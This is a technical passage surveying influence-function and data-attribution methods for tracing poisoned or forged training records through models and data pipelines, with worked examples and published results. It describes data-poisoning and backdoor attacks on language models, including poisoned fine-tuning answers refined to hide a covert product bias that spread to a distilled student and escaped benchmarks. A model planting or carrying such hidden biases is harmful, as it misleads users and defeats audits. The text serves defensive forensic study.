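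The column and row keep only part of each gradient, between 30 and 39 percent of its squared size in tests on GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B. Li and colleagues found that storing such rough copies of larger tables worked better than storing accurate copies of smaller ones.

For OLMo-3-7B and its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGRA stored 1,639 GiB of gradients and took 782 seconds to score 1,000 model answers. LoRIF needed only 81 GiB and 36 seconds, though its scores were slightly less accurate. With a larger projection, LoRIF gave clearly better scores than LoGRA in 470 seconds, using 647 GiB. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus-70B, and 3.8 million examples.

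Building the store is much slower than using it. Construction took about three days for OLMo-3-7B on one high-end graphics processor and about eight days for Apertus-70B on two. The store is worth building when an organisation expects to investigate many decisions. It helps much less when an analyst has only one decision to explain, because any gradient method has to go through the training data once.

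To save time, Li and colleagues cut each training example off after 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) for OLMo and after 512 for Apertus. If an attacker placed harmful text after the cutoff, the stored gradient would not reflect it. They also scored only fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than the data used for a language model's initial training.

On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC still gave the most accurate scores in the comparison, but it took 20 hours to score 487 passages of text. The most accurate version of LoRIF took under five minutes once its store had been built.

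### Sampling nearby parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by trying out many slightly different versions of the model. They draw parameters at random from the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left( -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2 \right),$$

which favours parameters that fit the training data well and stay close to the trained model. The number γ sets how close. For each draw, the software records the loss on every training record and the value of the target quantity. With a positive score again meaning that removal raises the target quantity, the influence of a record is the covariance of the two:

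$$I_{\text{Bayes}}(z) = \operatorname{Cov}\left( L(z, \theta),\, g(\theta) \right).$$

A positive covariance means that the target quantity tends to be higher in versions of the model that fit the record badly. Removing that record from training would therefore tend to raise the target quantity.

In the four-record example, with γ = 0, the draws of θ follow a bell curve with mean 0.467 and variance 1/60. The covariance between the loss on the poisoned record and the score at x = 2 is then 0.498, the same as the first-order estimate. This match is expected, because Kreer and colleagues prove that the leading term of their score is the classical influence function with damping. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that this happens because random parameters spread out furthest in flat directions, so their spread has the same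 form as the inverse of the damped curvature. Sampling therefore avoids the matrix, but it still treats removal as a small change in weight, and in this example it also predicts that the system would decline the case.

The software produces the draws by starting from the trained model and repeatedly taking a small training step, pulling the parameters back towards θ̂ and adding random noise. This method works on any network whose gradients software can calculate, whereas EK-FAC handles only certain kinds of layer. The sampling method's accuracy depends on whether the draws follow the intended distribution, which is hard to achieve for neural networks. There is also no settled theory for choosing γ.

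Every draw requires running the model on all the candidate records, so the computation grows with the number of draws times the number of candidates. But sampling doesn't require fitting curvature tables first. Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC when the fitted tables can be reused for many decisions, and sampling when there are few decisions. They also recommend sampling for scores on individual words, because one set of draws gives the influence of every token in the training text on every token in the answer.

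### Retraining on many subsets

If a model is small enough to retrain thousands of times, an analyst can measure influence without gradients. Removing one record at a time understates the effect of duplicates, and in a neural network a single removal can have less effect than a change of random seed. Datamodels, which Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, use random subsets instead. The analyst trains m models, each on a different random subset S_j of the training set, and records the target quantity g_j for each. A regression then predicts the target quantity from the records that each subset contained:

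$$\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \sum_{i \in S_j} \beta_i - g_j \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\beta_i|.$$

The weight βᵢ estimates how much including record i raises the target quantity, so −βᵢ is its influence under the removal convention. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant records to zero. Datamodels do not assume that the change is tiny, but they still treat the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues say that estimating the weights accurately may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. They describe datamodels as a kind of oracle for judging methods that need less computation, and they report that TRAK can match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

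Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou published in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method adds the training records one at a time and retrains the model after each addition. A record's value is the average change from adding it, over all possible orders. In the four-record example, if the model predicts zero before it has any data, adding the poisoned record changes the score at x = 2 by −0.985 on average. Removing it from the full set changes the score by +1.067, so the two measures roughly agree here apart from the sign.

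Leave-one-out and Data Shapley scores differ more when an attacker inserts near-identical records. Removing one copy may change little because the others remain. Data Shapley instead averages a record's effect over every order in which the records could be added, and each copy comes before the others in some of those orders, so each gets a share of the blame. Calculating the average exactly requires a model for every subset of the training set, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional record, so practical versions sample orders at random. Data Shapley usually measures a record's value to overall performance, which suits an audit of data suppliers better than the investigation of a single decision.

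### Choosing a method

Koh and Liang's formula is still the basis of most of these methods, but few analysts would now apply their iterative calculation to a large language model. In recent work on such models, researchers store compressed gradients, as in LoRIF, and use EK-FAC when accuracy matters more than speed. Bayesian sampling is the newest alternative, and researchers have had less time to find its weaknesses. Retraining on subsets of the data is still practical for small models and serves as a standard for testing the other methods.

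An analyst can also combine methods, for example by using stored gradients to pick a few thousand suspect training examples out of millions, then ranking those with a slower method.

| Model | Access besides the training data | Purpose | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Final parameters | Explain any decision | Influence function with the leverage correction |
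| Small model that retrains in seconds or minutes | Training code | Explain a few decisions without relying on gradients | Datamodels |
| Small model that retrains in seconds or minutes | Training code | Value each record or supplier | Data Shapley with sampled orders |
| Neural network with up to a few hundred million parameters | Final parameters | Explain a few decisions | EK-FAC, or Hessian-vector products if it has layers that EK-FAC can't handle |
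| Neural network of any size | Checkpoints and learning rates | Find when in training a record had its effect | TracIn |
| Language model with billions of parameters | Final parameters | Explain a batch of decisions as accurately as possible | EK-FAC |
| Language model with billions of parameters | Final parameters and storage for compressed gradients | Investigate new decisions regularly | LoRIF |
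| Any network with calculable gradients | Final parameters | Compare a short list of suspects, or trace individual words | Bayesian sampling |

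## Following influence through several processing stages

An influence function scores the records used to train a model. In a working system, earlier stages clean, join and fill in data before it reaches the model, and later stages turn the model's output into an action. A forged record can change the decision at any of these stages without being in the model's training set.

Suppose a system multiplies one measurement by 0.02 and flags the case if the resulting score is 0.5 or more. A case arrives with the measurement missing, so the system fills the gap with the mean of a reference column. The column should hold 10, 20 and 30, but someone has added a forged row with the value 100. This raises the mean from 20 to 40 and the score from 0.4 to 0.8, so the system flags a case it should have let through.

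The model's only parameter, 0.02, dates from before the forgery. An influence function would score only the model's training records, so it would assign no influence to the forged row, which isn't one of them. Feature attribution would point to the measurement of 40, which doesn't look unusual. To find the cause, the analyst has to trace where the 40 came from.

### Derivatives, provenance and reruns

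Where a stage is smooth, the chain rule carries influence through it. Write v for the forged value, m for the mean and s for the score. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dv} = \frac{ds}{dm} \cdot \frac{dm}{dv} = 0.02 \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.005.$$

If the true value was 20, correcting the row lowers v by 80 and the score by 0.4, which gives the right score of 0.4. The answer is exact because both stages are linear in v.

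Deleting the row is less simple, because the mean then covers three rows instead of four. The mean changes at a rate of (100 − 40)/4 = 15 as the row's weight changes, so the first-order estimate after deletion is a mean of 25 and a score of 0.50, exactly on the threshold, but the true mean is 20. The leverage correction for linear regression fixes this too, because a mean is a linear regression with only a constant term. Each row's leverage is 1/4, so the corrected drop is 15/(1 − 1/4) = 20, which is exact.

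Filters and joins keep, drop or match whole records, so derivatives don't help and the analyst needs record-level provenance, which lists the input rows behind each output row. Database researchers write this as a formula in which each input row has a variable, equal to 1 if the row is present and 0 if it is deleted. A joined row gets the product of its two sources' variables, so it disappears if either source does. If a hospital joins its patient records to a table of laboratories, the analyst can use the formulas to find which training records would disappear if a forged laboratory row were deleted.

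For an aggregate such as a mean, provenance identifies the rows that went into it, and the analyst recalculates the value without the suspect row. A filter that depends on an aggregate needs more care. Suppose a later stage keeps only the rows below the column mean. The row with the value 30 passes while the mean is 40, but it would fail if the mean were 20. A provenance record that lists that row as its only source would omit its dependence, through the mean, on the forged row.

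Thresholds have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the analyst has to rerun the system from the altered stage onwards and check whether the action changes. In the missing-value example, this takes one mean, one multiplication and one comparison. If the affected stages include training a model, derivatives and provenance can narrow the list of possible causes before any retraining.

### Shapley values over whole data pipelines

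Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, present a system called Datascope that extends Data Shapley from a model's training records to the rows entering a pipeline. With n input rows, the value of row i is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \right].$$

S ranges over every subset of the other rows. The utility u(S) is the final model's quality, such as its accuracy on a validation set, after the pipeline processes S and trains the model on the result.

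Estimating these values by sampling often took an hour for only 1,000 rows. Datascope is faster because it replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the most common label among the K training records most similar to it. Only those K records affect the prediction, so the software can count the subsets that lead to each outcome instead of training a model on each subset.

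With K = 1, a validation case's closest training record, A, might have a forged label while the next closest, B and C, have correct labels. Adding A spoils a correct prediction unless A is added first, so averaging over all orders of adding the records gives A a value of −2/3 and B and C 1/3 each. If the pipeline made B and C by rotating a single photograph, deleting the photograph removes both, leaving only two inputs to value. A's source then gets −1/2 and the photograph gets +1/2.

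The counting is efficient for three types of pipeline. In a map pipeline, each input row becomes one training record, and in a fork pipeline it can become several. In a one-to-many join, one row of a side table can contribute to many training records. For a map pipeline with N rows, the time grows with N², or with N log N if K = 1, and for joins the bound is N⁴.

Many pipelines also calculate a statistic over a whole column, for example to rescale it. Every output then depends on every input, which makes the fast counting impossible. Datascope therefore calculates the statistic once from all the data and keeps it fixed when rows are added or removed. With this approximation, most of the roughly 500,000 Microsoft pipelines that Karlaš and colleagues examined fit the map or fork pattern.

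Karlaš and colleagues expect the approximation to fail rarely because one row seldom moves a statistic much in a large dataset. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker can choose a value extreme enough to move the mean. In the missing-value example, the approximation would hold the mean at 40 and miss the forged row's entire effect. Where the approximation fails, they recommend the slower sampling method. For a single suspect row, recalculating the statistic without it is a quick check.

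In their main tests, the researchers flipped each training label with a probability of 50 percent, then repaired the labels in the order that Datascope suggested. They used samples of 1,000 examples from census records, clothing images and newsgroup posts. Model accuracy generally rose about as fast as with sampled Shapley values, sometimes faster, and both methods beat random order. Datascope ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the sampling method for logistic regression and up to 10,000 times faster for XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees. It also handled datasets of up to a million rows in minutes.

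These were two-class tasks, so after half the labels were flipped, the training labels carried no information about the right answers. The ranking could succeed only because the validation labels were correct. An investigator likewise needs a validation set with labels they can trust, and that includes cases the attack affects, such as inputs with a backdoor's trigger.

Karlaš and colleagues also divided the data among 100 simulated providers, whose shares of wrong labels ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and valued each provider's data as a unit. An organisation that buys data could use this version to decide whose records to inspect first.

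### Complaints about query results

Stages after the model can hide which predictions were wrong. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that predicts which of its clients' customers will stop buying and shows the clients only totals on a chart. A change to a client's website can corrupt the training data that the company collects from it, and after retraining the total suddenly drops. The client can tell that the total is wrong but can't identify any of the misclassified customers.

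Wu and colleagues built Rain, a system that starts from a user's complaint about the result. The user can say that a value should be equal to, at least or at most some number, or that a row shouldn't be there. Rain looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would resolve the complaint. Trying every set could take 2ⁿ rounds of retraining for n records, so Rain instead ranks the records by influence, deletes the top few (ten at a time in the experiments), retrains the model and repeats.

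A count of yes-or-no predictions has no useful slope, so Rain's main method, Holistic, replaces each prediction with the model's probability. The number of customers predicted to leave becomes the sum of their probabilities. In more complex queries, "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These rules treat x and y as independent, which may not be true. If r(θ) is the resulting total and the user says it should be X, the target quantity is

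$$q(\theta) = (r(\theta) - X)^2.$$

Holistic ranks training records by how much removing each one would lower q, using the standard influence function.

The substitution can fail. Suppose four customers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.2, and the query counts those above 0.5. The count is 1, but the probabilities add up to 2. If the user says the count should be 2, q and its slope are already zero, so every training record gets a score of zero.

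Rain's other method, TwoStep, first finds the smallest set of predictions to flip so that the query gives the desired result. It then searches for the training records behind those predictions. This works well if only one set of flips gives that result. But if a count of 50 customers predicted to leave should be 51, any customer predicted to stay could be the misclassified one, and the solver's choice is arbitrary. Rain uses TwoStep when only one set of flips is possible and Holistic otherwise.

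Wu and colleagues systematically corrupted labels in four datasets (publications, census records, emails and handwritten digits), for example by relabelling 1s as 7s. Holistic recovered the largest share of the corrupted records, and in some settings the alternatives found none. One alternative ranked records by their training loss, which can miss systematic errors because the model learns to fit them. It could miss a consistent batch of poisoned records for the same reason. A single complaint about a total could also be more useful than hundreds of individually labelled mistakes.

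Rain assumes that the query and the data it reads are correct. In the missing-value example, the forged row is in that data, so Rain would suggest deleting training records that didn't cause the error. Older database tools trace a result to the rows that the query read, but not to the model's training data. An analyst who doesn't know whether the fault is in the queried data or the training data needs both kinds of tool.

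### From a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

Training can itself have several stages. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular purpose. An influence function that covers only the fine-tuning data cannot score a poisoned pretraining record.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, connect the two stages. Write W for the parameters that both stages use and Θ for those that only fine-tuning trains. In the simpler case, fine-tuning leaves W unchanged. Removing a pretraining record shifts W by ΔW, which the ordinary influence function estimates. Fine-tuning would then settle on a different Θ:

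$$\Delta\Theta \approx -F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1} F_{\Theta W}\, \Delta W.$$

Here F is the fine-tuning loss, F_ΘΘ is its curvature with respect to Θ, and F_ΘW measures how its slopes for Θ change as W changes. The target quantity g changes through both sets of parameters:

$$\Delta g \approx \nabla_W g^\top \Delta W + \nabla_\Theta g^\top \Delta\Theta.$$

If fine-tuning also updates W, the pretrained values are only a starting point. When the fine-tuning loss has a single minimum, training reaches it from any start, so the pretraining data has no influence on the result. But neural networks usually settle near where they began. Chen and colleagues represent this by adding to the fine-tuning loss a small penalty for moving W away from its pretrained values.

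To test the scores, they pretrained a small network to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They then removed individual pretraining images, repeated both training stages and compared the actual change in loss with the score. The correlation was 0.62 when fine-tuning kept the shared parameters fixed and 0.40 when it updated them. In a similar test on handwritten digits with fixed shared parameters, the correlation was 0.47 with the curvature terms and 0.17 without them.

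A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for only 16 percent of the variation in the true changes. Scores this rough can help an analyst choose records to test, but they can't establish which record caused an error. They also did little to help clean the data. Removing the 10 percent of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy from 58.15 to 58.36 percent, while removing a random 10 percent lowered it to 58.08 percent.

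More fine-tuning appears to weaken the influence of pretraining data. When Chen and colleagues tripled both the fine-tuning examples and the training steps, the average size of the scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15. Scores were also higher when the two tasks were similar, averaging 0.055 when the network was fine-tuned on birds and frogs again, but 0.025 when the new task was to tell cars from deer.

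*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* extends the method to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Up to a constant factor, the score of a pretraining record z is

$$\nabla g(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top \left( H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I \right)^{-1} H_{\text{pre}}^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{pre}}),$$

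where "pre" and "ft" mark the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The first two factors give the record's effect on the pretrained parameters. The next determines how much of that effect survives fine-tuning, and the last converts it into a change in the answer. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the share that survives is α/(h + α). With α = 0.0001, all of the effect survives where h is zero, but only about 1 percent survives where h is 0.01. EK-FAC supplies both curvature matrices.

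The method assumes that fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters far. In the two pairs of models the researchers checked, the distance was at most 8 percent of the size of the pretrained parameters.

They then asked a 560-million-parameter model, BLOOMZ-560m, factual questions and looked for sentences that stated the answers. With light damping, the two-stage score found these sentences more often than single-stage influence or word matching did, but with heavier damping it had little advantage over single-stage influence. Even the best results were "far from perfect retrieval". The test also doesn't measure the effect of removing a sentence, because a sentence can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

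In a case study, a larger model, dolly-v2-3b, answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article said that they are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from 19th-century Kyoto. An investigator who treated this top-ranked document as the source of the error would have blamed an accurate page. The method also scores only documents close in meaning to the question, a shortcut with much the same risk as the word matching that Grosse and colleagues tried.

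### Poison that passes from one model to another

In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether poison in the teacher's training data would reach the student. Their attacker can only add examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the added answers do the requested task and promote a fictional company called Gibble. Over several rounds, one language model wrote these answers and another scored how biased they looked, until the promotion was hard to spot.

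The teacher was Google's Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and the student was Gemma2-2B, trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers. One version of the attack promoted Gibble only in summaries of product reviews, while the other tried to promote it in as many tasks as possible. The table gives the share of answers that promoted Gibble, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
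|---|---|---|---|
| 25 poisoned examples, one task | Target task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 poisoned examples, one task | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 poisoned examples, many tasks | Tasks used for distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 poisoned examples, many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The evidence is weak on the target task, where the student's rate was 7.5 points higher than the teacher's but the reported margins were 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. The sixfold increase on new tasks is much larger than its margins. A likely reason is that the student was trained on far more of the promotion. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples mentioned Gibble, but at a rate of 69 percent, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 would have.

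The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on a standard knowledge test, so routine benchmarking would not have revealed the attack.

None of the attacker's examples is in the student's training set. An influence function for the student would correctly identify the teacher's promotional answers, but it couldn't trace the bias beyond them. The analyst would then need to analyze the teacher separately, with the probability of one of those answers as the target quantity. Ordinary derivatives don't connect the two analyses, because the teacher's output is a sequence of whole words. Deleting the promotional answers and retraining could fix the student, but the teacher would pass the same bias to its next student.

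The second analysis requires the teacher's training data, which a company that pays to distil someone else's model is unlikely to have. The company can still compare a model's behaviour before and after a training stage. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for fine-tuning, using only the two models' outputs. The method first finds the three tasks, out of 141 candidates, on which the models' word probabilities differ most. It then looks for phrases that appear in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original model's.

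Sun and colleagues evaluated the method on 216 poisoned models and report that it often identified both the task and the planted content, with few false alarms on clean models. The method can show that a training stage introduced a bias, but not which records did. It also assumes that the poisoned task is among the candidates.

### Feedback loops and the people who act on the output

A system's output can become part of its later input. Suppose the system in the missing-value example saves each filled value in the reference column. After it fills two gaps, the column holds 10, 20, 30, 100, 40 and 40. Deleting the forged row now leaves a mean of 28, so the next case with a missing value scores 0.56 and the system still flags it. To undo the attack, the analyst must also remove the two saved values, which is possible only if the provenance record shows that they depended on the forged row.

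Some feedback loops can't be rerun. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. If a forged record caused the refusal, the lender's later training data lacks the repayment history that the loan would have produced. The analyst has to estimate that history, so the influence score depends partly on the estimate.

Distillation is like one pass through a feedback loop, because one model's output becomes another's training data. Chaudhari and colleagues measured only one pass, so their results don't show whether the bias would keep spreading if the student's output were used to train another model.

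A person may also review the system's output before any action is taken. Suppose reviewers confirm 70 percent of the cases that the system flags and never see the rest. In the original example, deleting the forged row removes the flag, so it lowers the chance of action on that case from 70 percent to zero. If reviewers rejected every such flag, the row would have the same influence on the system's output but none on the action.

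An analyst can test how a flag affects human reviewers by randomly assigning similar reviewers to see the case with or without the flag, then comparing how often each group acts. This is better than having the same person review the case twice, because that person may remember it.

The experiments on these methods don't go that far. Chen and colleagues measured changes in loss, and Karlaš and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness. Chaudhari and colleagues counted answers that promoted Gibble but didn't measure how many readers would follow the advice. Rain relies on a person to notice a wrong result, but Wu and colleagues generated the complaints from the correct answers. They also tested complaints with wrong values, but these were simulated too, so the experiments don't measure how often real users would notice a suspicious total or what they would say about it.

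## Checking whether the influence scores are right

An influence method will rank the training records whether or not its scores are accurate. The four main ways to check the scores, from weakest to strongest, are to compare them with those from other methods, plant poisoned records and see whether the method finds them, compare the effects the scores predict with the behavior of models retrained on random subsets of the data, and retrain without the suspected records.

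### Agreement between methods

The quickest check is to score the same decision with two methods and compare their top records. If the lists differ, the analyst shouldn't rely on either without a further test. Even if they match, the methods may share an error.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the harmful ones. Koh and Liang's sampling method was right 0.3 percent of the time, and the plain product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature, 0.1 percent. Picking at random would have been right 8 percent of the time.

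The two methods failed together because they were nearly the same. Li and colleagues argue that damping had almost cancelled the curvature correction that distinguished them. Agreement between methods is better evidence that the scores are right when the methods work differently, as a gradient method and datamodels do.

### Recovering planted poison

For a stronger check, the analyst poisons a copy of the training set, trains a model on it and sees whether the method ranks the planted records first. Because the analyst knows which records are poisoned, they can calculate exact precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged). Another common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned record scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5.

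K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, proposed planted backdoors as a test after finding that single-record retraining was an unreliable reference. They trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits and about 800 handwritten letters, then compared the scores from pairs of models that differed only in their random starting parameters. On the digits, influence-function scores had a correlation of 0.02 between models, while TracIn scores had a correlation of 0.78. The measured effects of removing each record and retraining had a correlation of only 0.04.

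The next test averaged each record's scores over 20 models and compared the result with the average from another 20. TracIn's correlation rose to 0.94. Averaging didn't improve the correlation for influence functions, and it improved the correlation for actual retraining only on the digits, where it reached 0.60. A likely reason is that one record in a thousand barely changes such a model, so 20 runs are too few to average out the randomness.

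For the backdoor test, K and Søgaard added a trigger to some training images of one class (100 images of 0 in the digit data) and relabelled them as the other. They then averaged the scores for triggered test images over 20 models. On the digits, every method they tested gave the poisoned records more influence than the clean ones. On the letters, only TracIn and a method that compares the directions of gradients did so. Consistent scores can be wrong. Representer point selection, which relies on the network's last hidden layer, failed on the letters even though its two 20-model averages had a correlation of 0.94.

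A method can also find planted poison without estimating influence. In the Llama2-7b experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the training example whose internal representation was most similar to that of the case, and it was harmful 97.7 percent of the time. This helps find suspect examples, but similarity alone doesn't predict the effect of removing them.

### Retraining on random subsets

Park and colleagues evaluated TRAK with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well influence scores predict the effect of removing training data. The analyst retrains the model on many random subsets, often half of the training data each, and sums the influence scores of each subset's records to predict how that model's output will rank against the others. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if the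 scores are uninformative.

The earlier four-record example shows the calculation. The attacker's record is (4, 0), and the target quantity is the score at x = 2. Reversing the signs of the estimated removal effects gives contributions of 0.036, 0.142, 0.320 and −0.498. The four records have six subsets of size two.

| Records in the subset | Sum of contributions | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
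| (1, 1) and (4, 0) | −0.462 | 0.12 |
| (2, 2) and (4, 0) | −0.356 | 0.40 |
| (3, 3) and (4, 0) | −0.178 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 0.178 | 2.00 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 3) | 0.356 | 2.00 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 3) | 0.462 | 2.00 |

The LDS is 0.94, short of 1 only because the three honest pairs tie after retraining. Yet the same estimates wrongly predicted a refusal even without the attacker's record. The LDS checks only the order of the effects, not their size, so a high value doesn't show that removing a record would move a decision across a threshold.

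Random subsets are also a poor way to check influence scores for repeated poison. Suppose an attacker plants 50 near-identical records and 15 are enough to create a backdoor. A random half of the training set will almost always contain at least 15 of them. Nearly every retrained model will then have the backdoor, and the LDS will mostly reflect the influence of ordinary records.

### Retraining without the suspected records

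The retraining test measures the counterfactual directly, but a single run isn't enough, because the random seed can also change the decision. Suppose retraining on all the data reverses the decision in 30 percent of runs. One reversal after removing the suspected records would then be weak evidence, but five in five runs would be strong evidence, because that would happen only 0.2 percent of the time if the records had no effect. The analyst should also retrain without a random batch of the same size and class, since losing any large batch might change a close decision.

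To save time, researchers often continue training from the finished parameters instead of starting again. This is risky with a backdoor because it may survive further training on clean data. An investigator who has time should start from new random parameters.

If removing the suspected records doesn't change the decision, they may still be part of the cause, because near-duplicates left in the training set can hide their effect. A negative result is weak evidence until the analyst has checked for these near-duplicates.

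### The fragility of influence functions in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the standard influence function on networks that don't meet its assumptions. They compared its estimates with the results of removing single records and continuing training from the trained parameters.

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of flower measurements small enough to allow calculation of the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower in deeper networks.

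For image models, the correlation varied widely. For a network with 2,600 parameters, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, even though the researchers looked only at the most influential training records. It was much lower for records with middling influence scores. For ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million parameters, the correlation was 0.22 on handwritten digits and below 0.15 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images.

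The ImageNet result depends as much on the reference as on the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the finished model for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of images to get a more reliable reference.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

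Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the formula accurately estimates something other than the effect of retraining. They identified five reasons why the two differ:

- A neural network's loss has many minima, so retraining from random parameters may end far from the original model.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the finished parameters, while ordinary retraining has no such restriction.
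- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no record is missing.
- The formula treats removal as a small change in weight.
- The software only approximates the product with the inverse curvature matrix.

Across tasks from regression to language modelling, most of the discrepancy came from the existence of many minima, the damping and the unfinished training. For most networks, the errors from treating removal as a small change and from approximating the matrix were at least ten times smaller. In the four-record example, by contrast, the training objective is convex and training is complete, so the entire error comes from treating removal as a small change.

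As a different reference, Bae and colleagues proposed the interpretation that Grosse and colleagues later adopted, and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of record z from n records, it gives the parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta_s, x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2,$$

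where θ_s stands for the finished parameters and f for the model's output. D_i is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output is from the old one. For squared error it is simply the squared difference. The first and last terms keep the outputs and parameters close to the original, while the middle one rewards fitting z worse.

To compare the references, the researchers deleted 20 random images, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and the change under each reference.

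| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Continued training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are rough. Some rank correlations with the PBRF were also lower, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Basu and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 for LeNet on one test image, but they removed the records with the highest estimated influence. Removing a random digit has so little effect that chance variation can easily hide it, which probably explains part of the difference.

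The two studies also disagree about network size. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the discrepancy, and they found that treating removal as a small change caused less error in wider networks. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

Bae and colleagues show in their reply that the formula is not a bad calculation. They also say that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. But an investigator who asks whether a decision would have been different without a supplier's records needs the answer that retraining gives, so the low correlations in the retraining columns still matter.

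### Groups of records

Adding up individual scores can understate a group's effect, as the example with two copies of (4, 0) showed. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters in logistic regression, where training is convex. On each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups of records with something in common, such as shared feature values or similar gradients. Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training records. They then compared each group's summed scores with the actual effect of removing it.

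The estimated effects were often much too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, so an analyst could use the scores to decide which of several suspicious batches to test first. When the target was the loss on a test case, the underestimation held only for groups whose removal raised the loss. Removing poison should lower the loss measured against the correct answer, so the analyst can't assume that the actual effect is at least as large as the estimate.

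Koh and colleagues also estimated the effect of each worker's examples in a language dataset written by crowdworkers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence, so an auditor can't assume that the largest supplier has the most influence.

Their theory does not guarantee such good results. They constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. They also showed that the estimate underestimates the effect most when few other records constrain the model in the same direction. This may be true of backdoors, because almost no clean records contain the trigger.

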